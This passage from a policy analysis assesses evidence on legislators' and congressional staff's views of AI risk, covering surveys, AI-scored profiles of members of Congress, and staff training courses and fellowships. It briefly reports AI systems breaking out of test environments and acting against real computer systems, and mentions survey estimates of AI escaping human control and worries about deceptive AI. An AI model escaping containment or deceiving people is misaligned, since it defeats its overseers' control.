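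On a separate Capitol Pulse question, 96% of Democratic staffers and 77% of Republican staffers said that government, rather than private industry, should regulate AI. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* gives the overall figure as 86%, but an overall share can't be lower than the shares for both age groups, which it reports as 88% for staffers over 30 and 94% for younger ones. The 86% is probably the midpoint between the two parties' figures, which is roughly how HillFaith describes it. The true share of all respondents would then be between 88% and 93%. The error is small and doesn't change the finding, but HillFaith gives no sample size for either question, so readers can't tell whether the percentages represent 50 staffers or 500, out of what it says are more than 12,000 congressional aides.

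Reports of these polls also tend to present staffers' views as lawmakers' views. Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* reports a Canvass poll of "top Hill staffers". A campaigner who cites it to tell a senator that most of the senator's colleagues want Congress to lead would be misreporting it, because only staffers took the poll.

The largest survey in this group covers how policymakers use AI, not what they think should be done about it. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026), published by Axios, reports on a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group. It found that 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, which put it level with experts and web searches. Among Republicans, 69% used AI every day and 5% did not use it in their work at all, compared with 57% and 13% of Democrats.

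Penta's respondents came from the administration and federal agencies as well as Congress, so the 27% doesn't describe congressional offices alone. If the figure is roughly right for them, some staffers will ask an AI system about the subject before meeting a campaigner, or about the campaigner's claims afterwards, and its answers could matter as much as the campaigner's handout.

### National security practitioners and the chance of catastrophe

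In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked directly about catastrophe. They surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals, and 87% worked or had worked for the US government. IST offered them $150 to answer more than 70 questions, which took 30 to 50 minutes.

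The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, funded the survey and is IST's partner in the wider project. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Two of the report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions and advised on the questionnaire. IST's policy is that supporters do not determine its conclusions.

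How IST recruited its respondents is a bigger concern than who funded the survey. It sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. As a result, 93% of the respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that such a sample may contain too many people who consider AI important. A larger sample from the same networks would have the same bias, although the report's foreword describes the sample size as "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased".

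There may have been no better way to survey this group, which Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said at the launch had been "very difficult to reach in the past" (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The survey is good evidence that experienced officials who work on AI take catastrophe seriously, but weak evidence about the national security establishment as a whole, and weaker still about legislatures. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's summary of the results, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 17% of those with government experience (about 16 people) had served in Congress as a member, staffer or employee of a support agency.

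The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 40% of survey respondents saw at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, defined as AI causing the deaths of at least 10 million people. The full report adds that 26% put the chance at 10% or more. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. When asked to rank threats to national security, 72% placed hostile use of AI, for example in biological or cyber weapons, among their top three, and 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems.

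Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% set the limit below 1%, 12% set it at 20% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name one. Comparing these limits with respondents' estimates of the risk gives the survey's best-known result, that 61% put the risk at or above their own limit.

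Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. The 61% is therefore about 34 people, fewer than a third of those who completed the survey, though the phrase in the press release is "a majority of national security experts". Even if the 56 were a random sample, the margin of error would be 13 points, too wide to establish a majority.

Respondents chose from ranges, and the 61% who put the risk "at or above" their limit include 16% who chose the same range for both. Some of these may find the risk acceptable, since someone who thinks it is 1.5% and would tolerate 4% could choose the same range twice. The safer figure is the 45% of the 56 respondents who chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit. Even they don't necessarily expect disaster, because someone who sees a 2% risk and would accept only 0.5% is also over their limit.

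The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers running from 15% to 75%. The press release misreported the median as 33% of respondents expecting this to happen. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili went further and called respondents "very confident" that it would.

The answers on control and catastrophe are hard to reconcile. 87% saw at least a 10% chance of AI operating outside human control within a decade, but only 26% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2050, a much longer period. Many respondents must either think AI could escape control without killing millions, or have taken "outside human control" to mean something mild, such as software that acts faster than anyone can check. The press release describes the scenario as AI beyond control "with no way to regain it".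 If respondents had that in mind, it is strange that so few feared mass deaths.

Some respondents may have struggled with probabilities. They gave an early, a middle and a late date for when AI would reach human-level ability, and again for when it would surpass it. Nineteen of the 111 gave dates in an impossible order, such as a late date that fell before the middle one, though two of them had clearly reversed the labels. The respondents were experienced people who think about AI for a living, and a busy legislator would probably do no better.

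Since the survey closed on 15 July, OpenAI and other developers have disclosed incidents in which AI systems broke out of test environments and acted against real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili believes the incidents would have affected the results. If so, they would probably have increased respondents' concern.

### National legislators

The nearest equivalent for a national legislature is a British poll from May 2023, in which YouGov surveyed 108 MPs online for Appraise, a network for people who work in AI policy and advocacy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% felt optimistic about AI and only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. According to UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023), 6% believed existing regulators had the skills to handle AI, and Verdict reports that 69% lacked confidence in them. Carter's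 *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* reports that two-thirds were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content.

YouGov's sample matched the make-up of the Commons at the time. It included 108 of the 650 MPs, so the margin of error on the 44% is about 9 points, and the party samples are too small to compare reliably. UKTN called the opposition "even more sceptical" of regulators because 6% of Labour MPs trusted them, against 7% of Conservatives, but that one-point gap amounts to less than one MP. The general election of July 2024 then replaced about half the House, so even the reliable figures describe the previous Parliament.

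MPs felt they knew too little about AI, and this is the finding most likely to still hold, because other groups report the same thing. Half the local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. IST's respondents complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials" and of relying on industry for advice. People rarely exaggerate their ignorance to a pollster, so these answers are easier to trust than most.

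Sponsors affect which questions a survey includes at least as much as how people answer them. Appraise's poll covered jobs, fairness, the pace of development, disinformation and online safety, among other topics, and its published description does not mention catastrophe. James Boyd-Wallis, Appraise's co-founder, told UKTN that too much focus on "long-term fear factors" could distract from the benefits and risks of AI today. The Future of Life Institute wants policymakers to think harder about those fears, and the survey it paid for included questions about them.

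No published poll appears to have asked a sample of MPs, members of Congress or members of the European Parliament how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Commissioning one would not be very difficult, at least in the UK. Savanta polled 100 MPs and 100 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for the charity Carnegie UK, on ways of involving citizens in decisions (*Deliberative Democracy Polling*, 2026). It reached the MPs in about five weeks in the autumn of 2025, and weighted their answers by party, region, age, length of service and size of majority.

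Such a poll could borrow IST's definition of a catastrophe and its ranges, with a "don't know" option. It would give a usable picture of the Commons at one moment but would be much less useful for judging a campaign. If campaigners changed the minds of 30 MPs in a year, the true figure would move by less than 5 points, while the margin of error on the change between two polls of 100 MPs could be as much as 13 points.

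## Can lawmakers' views be read from what they say in public?

Few members of Congress will tell a pollster how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, but many have talked about AI in hearings, press releases or social media posts. Researchers can collect those statements, along with the bills members sponsor, and classify them by the views they express, without needing members to agree to take part. Because the statements are dated, researchers can also find out what members were saying in 2022, which a new survey can't do.

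The crudest method is to count mentions of AI. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that 173 pieces of legislation in the 2019 to 2021 Congress dealt with AI or mentioned it, and reported that mentions in bills and official reports had more than tripled since the previous Congress. These counts show rising attention but not what lawmakers think of AI, because a bill to subsidise it counts the same as a bill to ban it.

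Political scientists already use computers to analyse lawmakers' public statements. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025) classified about 4.7 million tweets, 2.4 million Facebook posts and 184,000 newsletters from members of Congress by purpose and by how partisan they were. Two much smaller projects in 2026 studied where members stood on AI, and their findings seem to conflict on whether members' positions depend on party.

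### An AI profile of every member

In *What Washington Says About AGI*, Roe (2026) used two AI models to score every member of Congress on their public statements about AI. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements and compiled quotes and notes. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then gave each member three scores: how seriously they take artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across most mental tasks), how much they worry that AI endangers humanity, and how far they see AI as a contest with China. Rerunning the process would cost about $300.

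Claude found no substantial quotes from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and Roe left them out of the analysis. Roe found that roughly 20 of the rest took AGI seriously, with no obvious link to ideology. The post names 21: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats.

Some names on the list are hard to dispute. Brad Sherman, a Democrat, expects new species more intelligent than humans and points out that Neanderthals fared badly after our own ancestors arrived. Other entries are weaker. The quote given for Eric Burlison, a Republican, calls AI "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century", but people say similar things about the smartphone. Dan Crenshaw's entry cites only a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone. The list is so short that if a stricter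 standard removed three or four Republicans, it would create a party split where Roe saw none.

### How much noise is in the scores?

The scores for China show how the system worked. GPT-4o was to give 0 to a member who didn't connect AI with China, 50 to one who cited China among other concerns, and 100 to one for whom the race with China was the only motive. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and Roe averaged across these instead of taking the likeliest one. If GPT-4o gave a 60% probability to a score of 90 and 40% to a score of 30, the member would get

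(0.6 × 90) + (0.4 × 30) = 66.

Good evidence supports this choice. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested several language models on three sets of political texts that people had already compared with each other. When the models named a score directly, they tended to give the same few numbers repeatedly, and those numbers differed between models. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, generally brought the results closer to the human judgements.

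The models matched human rankings more closely on some measures than on others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best prompted model's ranking correlated with the human one at 0.92 for the negativity of campaign adverts, but only at 0.66 for grandstanding in House hearings. GPT-4o, which Roe used, performed about as well as the other models. Judging whether a politician takes AGI seriously is probably more like spotting grandstanding than spotting an attack advert, because the reader has to infer an attitude from a few remarks. But not every disagreement is a model error. When Licht and colleagues asked four people to re-examine some of the worst disagreements in one set of texts, the four mostly agreed with the model.

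In a reply to a reader, Roe called the scores noisy but said they contained "much more signal than noise". Random errors still make real differences between the parties harder to see, and Roe judged the plots by eye, without a statistical test. The lack of an obvious split is therefore weaker evidence that the parties don't differ than a visible split would have been that they do.

Roe checked every quote in the post and many others in the data, and found very few errors. Roe also looked at an unstated number of GPT-4o's scores and thought them reasonable. These checks can catch invented quotes, but not real ones that Claude failed to find, so the 151 members recorded as silent are the least tested part of the data. Searching by hand for statements from 30 of them, chosen at random, would have given a fair idea of how many had really said nothing.

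### A journalist's database

In 2026, Anusha Mathur, an editor at the news outlet NOTUS, looked for public statements and bills from as many members as possible and personally sorted the members into three groups. Mathur usually classed members as "critical" if they had sponsored safeguards or spoken sceptically about AI, and as "positive" if they had argued for deregulation to advance AI. Those in between were "mixed".

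There was enough material to classify 256 members, a little under half of Congress (the party totals in the article add up to 255). Nearly 70% of the Republicans were classed as positive and fewer than 15% as critical. Nearly 60% of the Democrats were classed as critical and fewer than 15% as positive.

This need not contradict Roe's result, because the two projects measured different things. Roe's AGI score measures whether a member expects very capable AI, while Mathur's groups are based on whether the member welcomes AI and wants government to restrain it. Brett Guthrie, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, are both on Roe's list. Guthrie asks who will win "the war for AI", while Foster worries that AI systems will evolve to deceive, as many living things have. Both think AI is a very big deal, but Mathur's rules would probably put them in different groups.

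The Democrats on Roe's list are more often described as concerned about AI's dangers than the Republicans are. Roe describes nine of the ten Democrats, and Sanders, as at least somewhat concerned about safety, but only four of the ten Republicans, one of them with a "maybe". Most of the other six Republicans are on the list because they fear losing a race with China. Roe's scores for concern about humanity looked mostly like noise when plotted, but most of the highest scorers were Democrats.

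The difference affects what a briefing needs to cover. A Republican who already takes AGI seriously doesn't need an explanation of how powerful AI could become, and may see that potential power as a reason for America to build AI faster.

Mathur's groups combine a member's opinion of the technology with their opinion of regulation, so someone who is excited about AI and sponsors a bill to have it tested could be labelled "critical". The label also covers every kind of complaint. Mathur's example for Senator Ron Wyden is about Americans' privacy, so the 60% is not the share of Democrats who worry about loss of control. Mathur says that the method was subjective and that the material may not capture a member's full views.

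### What changed when the offices replied

Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their label, which Roe had not done. Ten gave interviews and another 38 sent statements. Communications staffers for Democrats anxiously called, emailed and texted to say that "critical" was too simple for their bosses' nuanced positions. The final version had about a dozen fewer Democrats in the "critical" group.

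Dave Min, a California Democrat, was one of the lawmakers whose label changed. He had said at a roundtable that without proper preparation for AI's effects, "I fear that we're going to have a revolution on our hands". After the email, his office sent a statement praising AI's "tremendous innovation" before mentioning safety and jobs, and Mathur changed Min's label to "mixed".

A dozen members are enough to change the party totals noticeably. Nearly 60% of the 134 Democrats, or about 80 people, were counted as critical, and adding 12 gives 92, or 69%. Before the emails, nearly 70% of Democrats would therefore have been counted as critical and nearly 70% of Republicans as positive. Almost all the objections sought a more positive label. Only one Democrat labelled "positive" objected, and the only Republican office to ask for a change wanted to move from "mixed" to very positive.

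It isn't clear that the new labels are more accurate. Min's remark at the roundtable may have been a rhetorical flourish, in which case the correction helped. But a press officer who learns that a journalist is about to publish a label has a strong reason to send something bland. Labels also changed only for members whose offices read the emails and cared enough to object, which is a form of non-response bias. Mathur's interpretation is that some Democrats are uncomfortable with looking fully anti-AI. That is a useful finding, and it would have been easier to study if the database had kept both the original label and the office's reply.

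### Whose words are they?

Staffers often write lawmakers' public statements, sometimes with a chatbot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna had pasted a chatbot's answer into the public summary of an amendment to a defence bill, including the words "Claude responded". A system like Roe's could therefore use one AI model to infer a politician's beliefs from text that another had written. That's fine for some purposes, since members are answerable for whatever goes out under their name, but such text is weak evidence of what they have thought about.

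Offices also choose their words with donors and colleagues in mind. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) describes an AI tool that a staffer for the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries built to follow other lawmakers' posts. In September 2026, after a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning about AI, the tool suggested that Jeffries avoid echoing the researcher's concerns, given the company's donations to Democrats. Jeffries' office said he did not know about the tool and never used its material. Still, such calculations are common in politics, and outsiders who read only the final statement can't see them.

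Members' language also varies with where they speak. According to UMass Amherst, Kelsey Shoub and colleagues analysed nearly 800,000 statements by 440 members of Congress. On average, members used their most polarising language on social media and their least polarising in newsletters and floor speeches. The two parties were easy to tell apart in every venue, but members' positions within their own party shifted from one venue to another. Profiles based on public statements are therefore more reliable for comparing the parties than for judging which of two Democrats is more worried about AI.

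Silence is the hardest thing to interpret. It is a clear result in a study of policy attention, but in a study of beliefs, a member who has never mentioned AI counts as missing data, like someone who ignores a survey. Some of the 151 may have worried about AI for years without seeing any advantage in saying so.

### Statements, votes and the events of September 2026

Both profiles were out of date within months. Rozen reported for Reuters that the Anthropic researcher's warning led lawmakers who rarely engage forcefully on AI to call for new rules. The reaction was broader than it had been to earlier warnings from AI company staff.

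*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, November 2026) presents a new count that builds on Roe's. By Amram's grading, 42 senators and 120 House members in the Congress that meets in January 2027 have made statements that take catastrophic risk seriously. Claude graded the members first, and Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade but checked the House grades less thoroughly.

Concern has very likely grown in the ten months between Roe's count of 21 members and this count of 162, but the eightfold difference is not a reliable measure of that growth. The two counts used different standards and addressed different questions, and the November elections changed the membership in between. Applying Amram's grading to everything members had said by January would show how much of the increase is real. This would take little work because the old statements are still available.

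Even a real increase in concern may not lead to laws. A commenter on Roe's post, new to policy work, warned that a politician can voice concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, since every bill has some flaw to object to. Lawmakers' votes can also be more favourable to regulation than their public statements suggest. Most Republicans in Mathur's database favour light-touch regulation, yet in 2025 the Senate overwhelmingly rejected a proposal from House Republicans to block most state and local AI regulation for ten years.

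For this reason, a good profile would list votes and sponsored bills separately from statements, much as Jacobson and colleagues used case studies as well as a survey. In Congress, the gap between statements and action was plain by the end of September. About three weeks after the rush of statements, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

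## What do courses and fellowships for staffers do?

Staffers write much of what members of Congress say about AI, so universities and think tanks run courses on it for them. Other organisations lend congressional offices technical specialists, often for about a year. The best-documented programme is Stanford University's Congressional Boot Camp on AI, partly because House staffers must disclose any work trip that an outside organisation pays for.

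### Three days at Stanford

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) holds the boot camp every August. Stanford ran its first course for congressional staff, on cybersecurity, in 2014 and followed it with one on AI in 2019. The annual series began in 2022.

Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026) invites applications from mid- to senior-level staff but not from congressional fellows, because the course is for permanent employees. Stanford pays for flights, hotel, meals and local transport, and gives each participant a certificate.

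In VentureBeat's *The Stanford University boot camp teaching Congress about AI*, Russell Wald, who helped found the programme, says HAI looks for a mix of parties, chambers, races and genders, and for people from members' personal offices as well as committees. Wald refuses to hold the course in Washington because "life is going to intervene", and staffers who have flown to California are less likely to skip part of it.

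LegiStorm, which tracks congressional staff, counted 24 participants in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, split almost evenly between the parties each year. Stanford HAI (2023) puts the 2023 figure at 28. LegiStorm used the participant lists in travel disclosures, which may include people who later dropped out. In 2024, for example, the list of House staffers shrank from 18 names before the trip to 16 afterwards, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2024).

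The 2025 House list has 15 names, not counting Senate staffers. Stanford HAI's booklet *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has biographies of 24 staffers: 11 from Democratic offices, ten from Republican offices and three from committees. A class of 27 is about one in 450 of the more than 12,000 congressional aides.

The course is cheap for its sponsor. LegiStorm's *Aug. 08-Aug. 11, 2022 group trip to Stanford, CA* puts the cost of the first trip at $51,349, or about $2,140 per staffer. That covers travel and hotels but not the professors' time.

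### How much of the course is about safety?

The 2026 course opened with sessions on human-centred design, data, chips, "safe and robust AI" and governance. At dinner, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson spoke about the future of work. The second day covered healthcare, robotics, education, government's use of AI, and business. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke at that evening's dinner with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. On the last day, the staffers toured a particle accelerator laboratory and attended sessions on science, energy, national security, law and AI agents.

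The table compares this agenda with those for 2022, 2024 and 2025. The 2022 agenda comes from Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The table includes hours of daytime sessions but not dinners, fireside chats or site visits.

| Subject | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and robust AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Governance and law | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
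| Data and privacy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jobs | 0.75 | 1 | dinner talk | dinner talk |
| National security and competition | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Other subjects | 10.25 | 8.75 | 11 | 10 |
| All daytime sessions | 15 | 16.75 | 15.5 | 15.5 |

Safety got one hour every time, about 6 or 7% of the total. The 2026 booklet describes that hour as a session on driverless vehicles and autonomous aircraft, with biased data and hard-to-explain decisions among the difficulties, so it was probably not about what campaigners call AI safety. The description has barely changed since August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Mykel Kochenderfer, whose early work was on preventing collisions between aircraft, was a speaker in all four years.

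Loss of control may have come up elsewhere. The 2025 description of the session on AI agents mentions "delegation of control", along with lost jobs and security flaws. Rob Reich, who spoke on governance in 2026, had recently spent a year advising the US government's AI Safety Institute. Speakers don't always stick to the description, and the session on agents could easily have covered what happens when they don't follow instructions. Still, this is a general course on AI policy, so a group that wants staffers to understand loss of control can't assume that Stanford has taught it. The broad coverage probably suits a health aide, who has more use for an hour on medical AI than a second hour on safety.

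In 2023 and 2024 the boot camp also included a crisis exercise. Staffers spent three hours playing the National Security Council during a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait in which the United States might use AI. The 2024 exercise had two 90-minute halves, with a briefing at the start and a discussion at the end. One of its organisers came from a war-gaming programme at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. The exercise isn't on the agendas for 2022, 2025 or 2026, although the introduction to the 2025 syllabus, attached to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form*, still listed one as part of the camp.

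It's a pity that HAI seems to have dropped the simulation, because it made staffers take decisions as well as listen. The format would also suit AI safety. Staffers could play officials on the day a developer reports that it has lost control of a system, and find out whether anyone has the legal power to shut the system down.

### Shorter courses and party networks

Other universities hold courses in Washington. In July 2024, experts from Johns Hopkins University met about 50 congressional staffers there to discuss AI in government, national security and ethics. Princeton had held similar sessions in May and June for federal agency and congressional staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024). Johns Hopkins reached nearly twice as many staffers in one day as Stanford did in three, and it didn't have to pay for flights. But a single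 day leaves much less time for questions, and staffers are close enough to their offices to be called back to work.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, trains conservatives. Samuel Hammond, who works there, told Transformer that Congress lacks technical talent, "especially on the right". The think tank's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship teaches mid-career staff from Congress and the administration. The foundation also co-sponsors the AI Policy Leadership Network, which offers more senior policymakers dinners, sessions with experts and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

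A conservative course may well reach Republicans whom a university can't. In the surveys of local officials and state legislators, Republicans were often nearly as worried about AI as Democrats but less willing to regulate it. They might take an argument for testing advanced models more seriously from a think tank that shares their doubts about government. But the course's participants don't meet the Democratic staffers they would need for a bipartisan bill, while those at Stanford spend three days with them.

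### Specialists on loan

A fellowship can also bring an expert into the office. TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, has a science and technology policy fellowship and assembled a "Rapid Response AI Cohort" for 2023–24.

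One member of that cohort was Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning specialist who had taught at Oregon State University. Wagstaff had a panel interview on 15 August 2023, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on 30 August to become Senator Mark Kelly's AI adviser (Wagstaff, 2026, talk slides). Other fellows had worked at Google, Microsoft, Meta, Stanford, the National Institutes of Health and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

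A specialist who works in an office for a year can do much more for it than a colleague who has taken a 15-hour course, for example by reading a draft bill the day it arrives or telling the senator when a lobbyist's claim is wrong. But these placements are temporary, and Wagstaff's ended in 2024. By August 2026, the people supporting Kelly's work on AI included Sydney Hess, a legislative assistant who also covered space, banking, immigration and public safety, and who was in that summer's Stanford class.

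Some fellows stay in Congress. Charlie Mlcek, also in the 2026 class, was an AI policy fellow with a House committee before joining Representative Bob Latta's staff to lead the office's AI work. Placements like this are worth much more to Congress than those after which the fellow returns to a university or company. The share of fellows who stay would therefore be a good measure of a programme, if it were measured again two or three years later.

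### Who pays and who speaks

The obvious objection to all these programmes is that their funders and speakers can influence what staffers learn. Stanford can partly answer the concern about funders. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy, paid most of the boot camp's costs in 2023, and Wald said that HAI's policy division takes no corporate funding. Both points need some caution because their source, Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, is a second-hand summary of a news story. Stanford declared itself the only sponsor for 2025 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form*.

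House travel rules favour universities as hosts. A university can pay for a trip of several days, but an organisation that employs a registered lobbyist can pay only for a one-day event, with a night or two in a hotel. Google spent $16.5m on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer, so it couldn't have flown House staffers to California for its own three-day course. It could still send speakers to Stanford's course, and its global head of AI policy spoke there that year on a panel with the head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, another investor and the founder of an AI start-up. OpenAI's chief financial officer spoke at dinner the same evening.

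Huang, who appeared in 2026, is the clearest example of a speaker with something at stake, because Congress may decide which countries Nvidia can sell chips to. Hammond told Transformer that Nvidia's view of such rules is "obviously prejudiced by their revenue strategy".

Some of the academic speakers also have business interests, which HAI discloses to staffers in the speaker biographies in its 2026 booklet. John Hennessy chairs the board of Google's parent company, Li runs an AI company, Rice sits on the board of another, and Philip Wong, who spoke about chips, advises the chipmaker TSMC as its chief scientist.

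Wald's replies answer only part of the objection. Choosing staffers from both parties keeps the course from favouring either one, and refusing corporate money protects the organisers from the most direct kind of pressure, but neither affects what Huang says over dinner. Wald's stronger argument, made to VentureBeat, is that Stanford's teachers come from many disciplines, whereas companies aim to develop products they can sell. The agenda supports this, because the 2026 business panel took up only one of the 15.5 daytime hours. Staffers also need to hear from companies they may have to regulate. The simplest improvement would be to put a well-informed critic on the same panel.

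The problem is harder with fellowships, because a fellow gives advice inside the office every day. Transformer reports criticism that such programmes too often have links to the technology industry. Those links are hard to avoid, as the AAAS cohort's former employers show, because many people who understand AI have worked for a company that makes it.

Critics can also read too much into links with technology companies. *Working the Refs*, a report by the watchdog Tech Transparency Project on academics with such links, includes the head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where one of the AAAS fellows used to work. One of the links is that the centre's research led to a charity whose founding directors include a Microsoft executive. A connection that remote is very weak evidence about anyone's advice. It would be more useful to know who pays a fellow's salary, and whether the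 fellow owns shares in an AI company or has a job waiting at one.

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asked Transformer why Congress depends on the private sector for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Congress sets its own budget and could hire experts for committees, the GAO or a revived Office of Technology Assessment. They would have no outside funder and wouldn't have to leave after a year.

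This seems right in principle, but AI companies offer pay that Congress can't match. The UK government dealt with the same problem by exempting its AI Security Institute from the usual limits on civil service pay. Congress could do something similar for a small team, but Kosar doesn't think it wants to spend the money. Until that changes, congressional offices without an outside fellow will often have no specialist.

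### What has anyone measured?

When Stanford was planning its cybersecurity course, someone on the Intelligence Committee told an organiser that raising staffers' knowledge from three to five on a ten-point scale would be a service to the nation. That was a sensible target, but Stanford does not appear to have published any such measurement for its AI course.

After the 2023 session, Stanford HAI reported attendance, a 40% rise in applications, praise from a participant and the later careers of earlier participants. One person from the 2019 class had joined President Biden's cabinet, and others held senior posts in federal agencies. These careers are better evidence that Stanford picks promising people than that they learn from the course.

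No published evaluation of these courses or fellowships appears to test what staffers knew before and after, compare later bills or hearings between offices that took part and similar ones that didn't, or count how many participants still work for Congress. Researchers have run controlled trials of other kinds of outreach to lawmakers, but apparently not of these programmes.

Comparing participants with other staffers wouldn't be enough to show what a course does, because the participants chose to apply. At least ten of the 24 staffers in Stanford's 2026 boot camp already handled AI for their office. One of them, Will Burns, had already worked on the House's AI task force. He works for Representative Jay Obernolte, who with a colleague released a draft framework for the most capable models in June, two months before the course. If Burns had attended in 2025 instead, the framework would have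 looked like a success for the boot camp.

The same problem arises with members' views. Dan Crenshaw, one of the Republicans on Roe's list of members who take AGI seriously, had a staffer at the boot camp in 2022 and another in 2024. The staffers may have influenced him, but his office was probably already interested in AI if it sent two people to California to learn about it.

Staff turnover makes it hard to follow up with participants. Of the 16 House staffers on the final list for 2024, three worked for members who had left the House by August 2026. At least four of the 2026 class had joined their current office since January 2025. Staffers can take their knowledge to another congressional office. Eric Henshall, for example, spent eight years with Representative Anna Eshoo and now advises Representative Sam Liccardo on technology. But researchers who track offices will lose people like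 Henshall. If they track individuals instead, they will find some in agencies or lobbying firms, where their training may no longer help Congress.

If HAI has more good applicants than places, it could solve the selection problem by drawing names at random within each party and chamber. The applicants who missed out would then be a fair comparison group. The difficulty would be numbers. With 28 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference in, say, the share whose office introduced an AI bill within a year could be as much as

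1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 28) ≈ 0.26

or 26 percentage points. If a third of each group had left Congress by then, it would be about 32 points. Even five years of results, with nobody leaving, would only bring it down to 12 points, and a three-day course is unlikely to have that large an effect on legislation.

Measuring knowledge is better, because the course should affect it directly. HAI could ask both groups ten questions about how developers train and test AI systems and how those systems fail, which would take a few minutes. It could ask them before the course and again six months later, when the staffers would have had time to forget what they learned.

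## How do lawmakers inform and organise one another?

Seth Magaziner, a Democratic congressman from Rhode Island, told NOTUS that he probably first realised how important AI was when talking to a colleague. When he was new to Congress, he asked Nancy Pelosi, the outgoing Speaker of the House, what she still hoped to achieve, and she told him that AI was the most important issue Congress would face. This is one politician's memory of a conversation several years ago, but few outsiders could make such an impression with a single remark.

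Colleagues have some advantages over even a well-informed outsider. They know how much an office can do about an issue and how it will look to voters. They also need each other's votes and risk losing support if they mislead a colleague, although a lobbyist who wants a second meeting has a similar reason to be honest. The biggest advantage may be political. A lawmaker who talks about extinction risk and keeps their seat shows the others that it is safe. The hypothetical MP Ruth Calder, for example, signed her campaign statement only after two colleagues had. Political scientists call this cue-taking and have tested it in experiments.

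### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, who then led the Senate's Democratic majority, said that committee hearings were not enough to deal with AI. Between September and December he held nine private "AI Insight Forums" with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four senators, who formed the Senate AI Working Group, reported that more than 150 experts took part. Schumer wanted the experts to debate each other "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", VentureBeat reported.

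*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) records that more than 65 senators came to the first forum. No campaign group could bring that many together. The 22 guests included Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and about 60% of the guests came from well-known technology companies. The organisers kept out the press and the public, and didn't let the senators ask questions.

Senators' attendance soon fell. Miller lists only two senators besides the hosts at the eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios", and five at the ninth, on national security. Turnout was low at both, so the subject of the eighth probably wasn't the main reason. Staffers kept coming, though. Mike Capps, the head of an AI company and a guest at the seventh forum, told Fortune (2023) that around 80 of them were taking notes and that other senators dropped in to listen.

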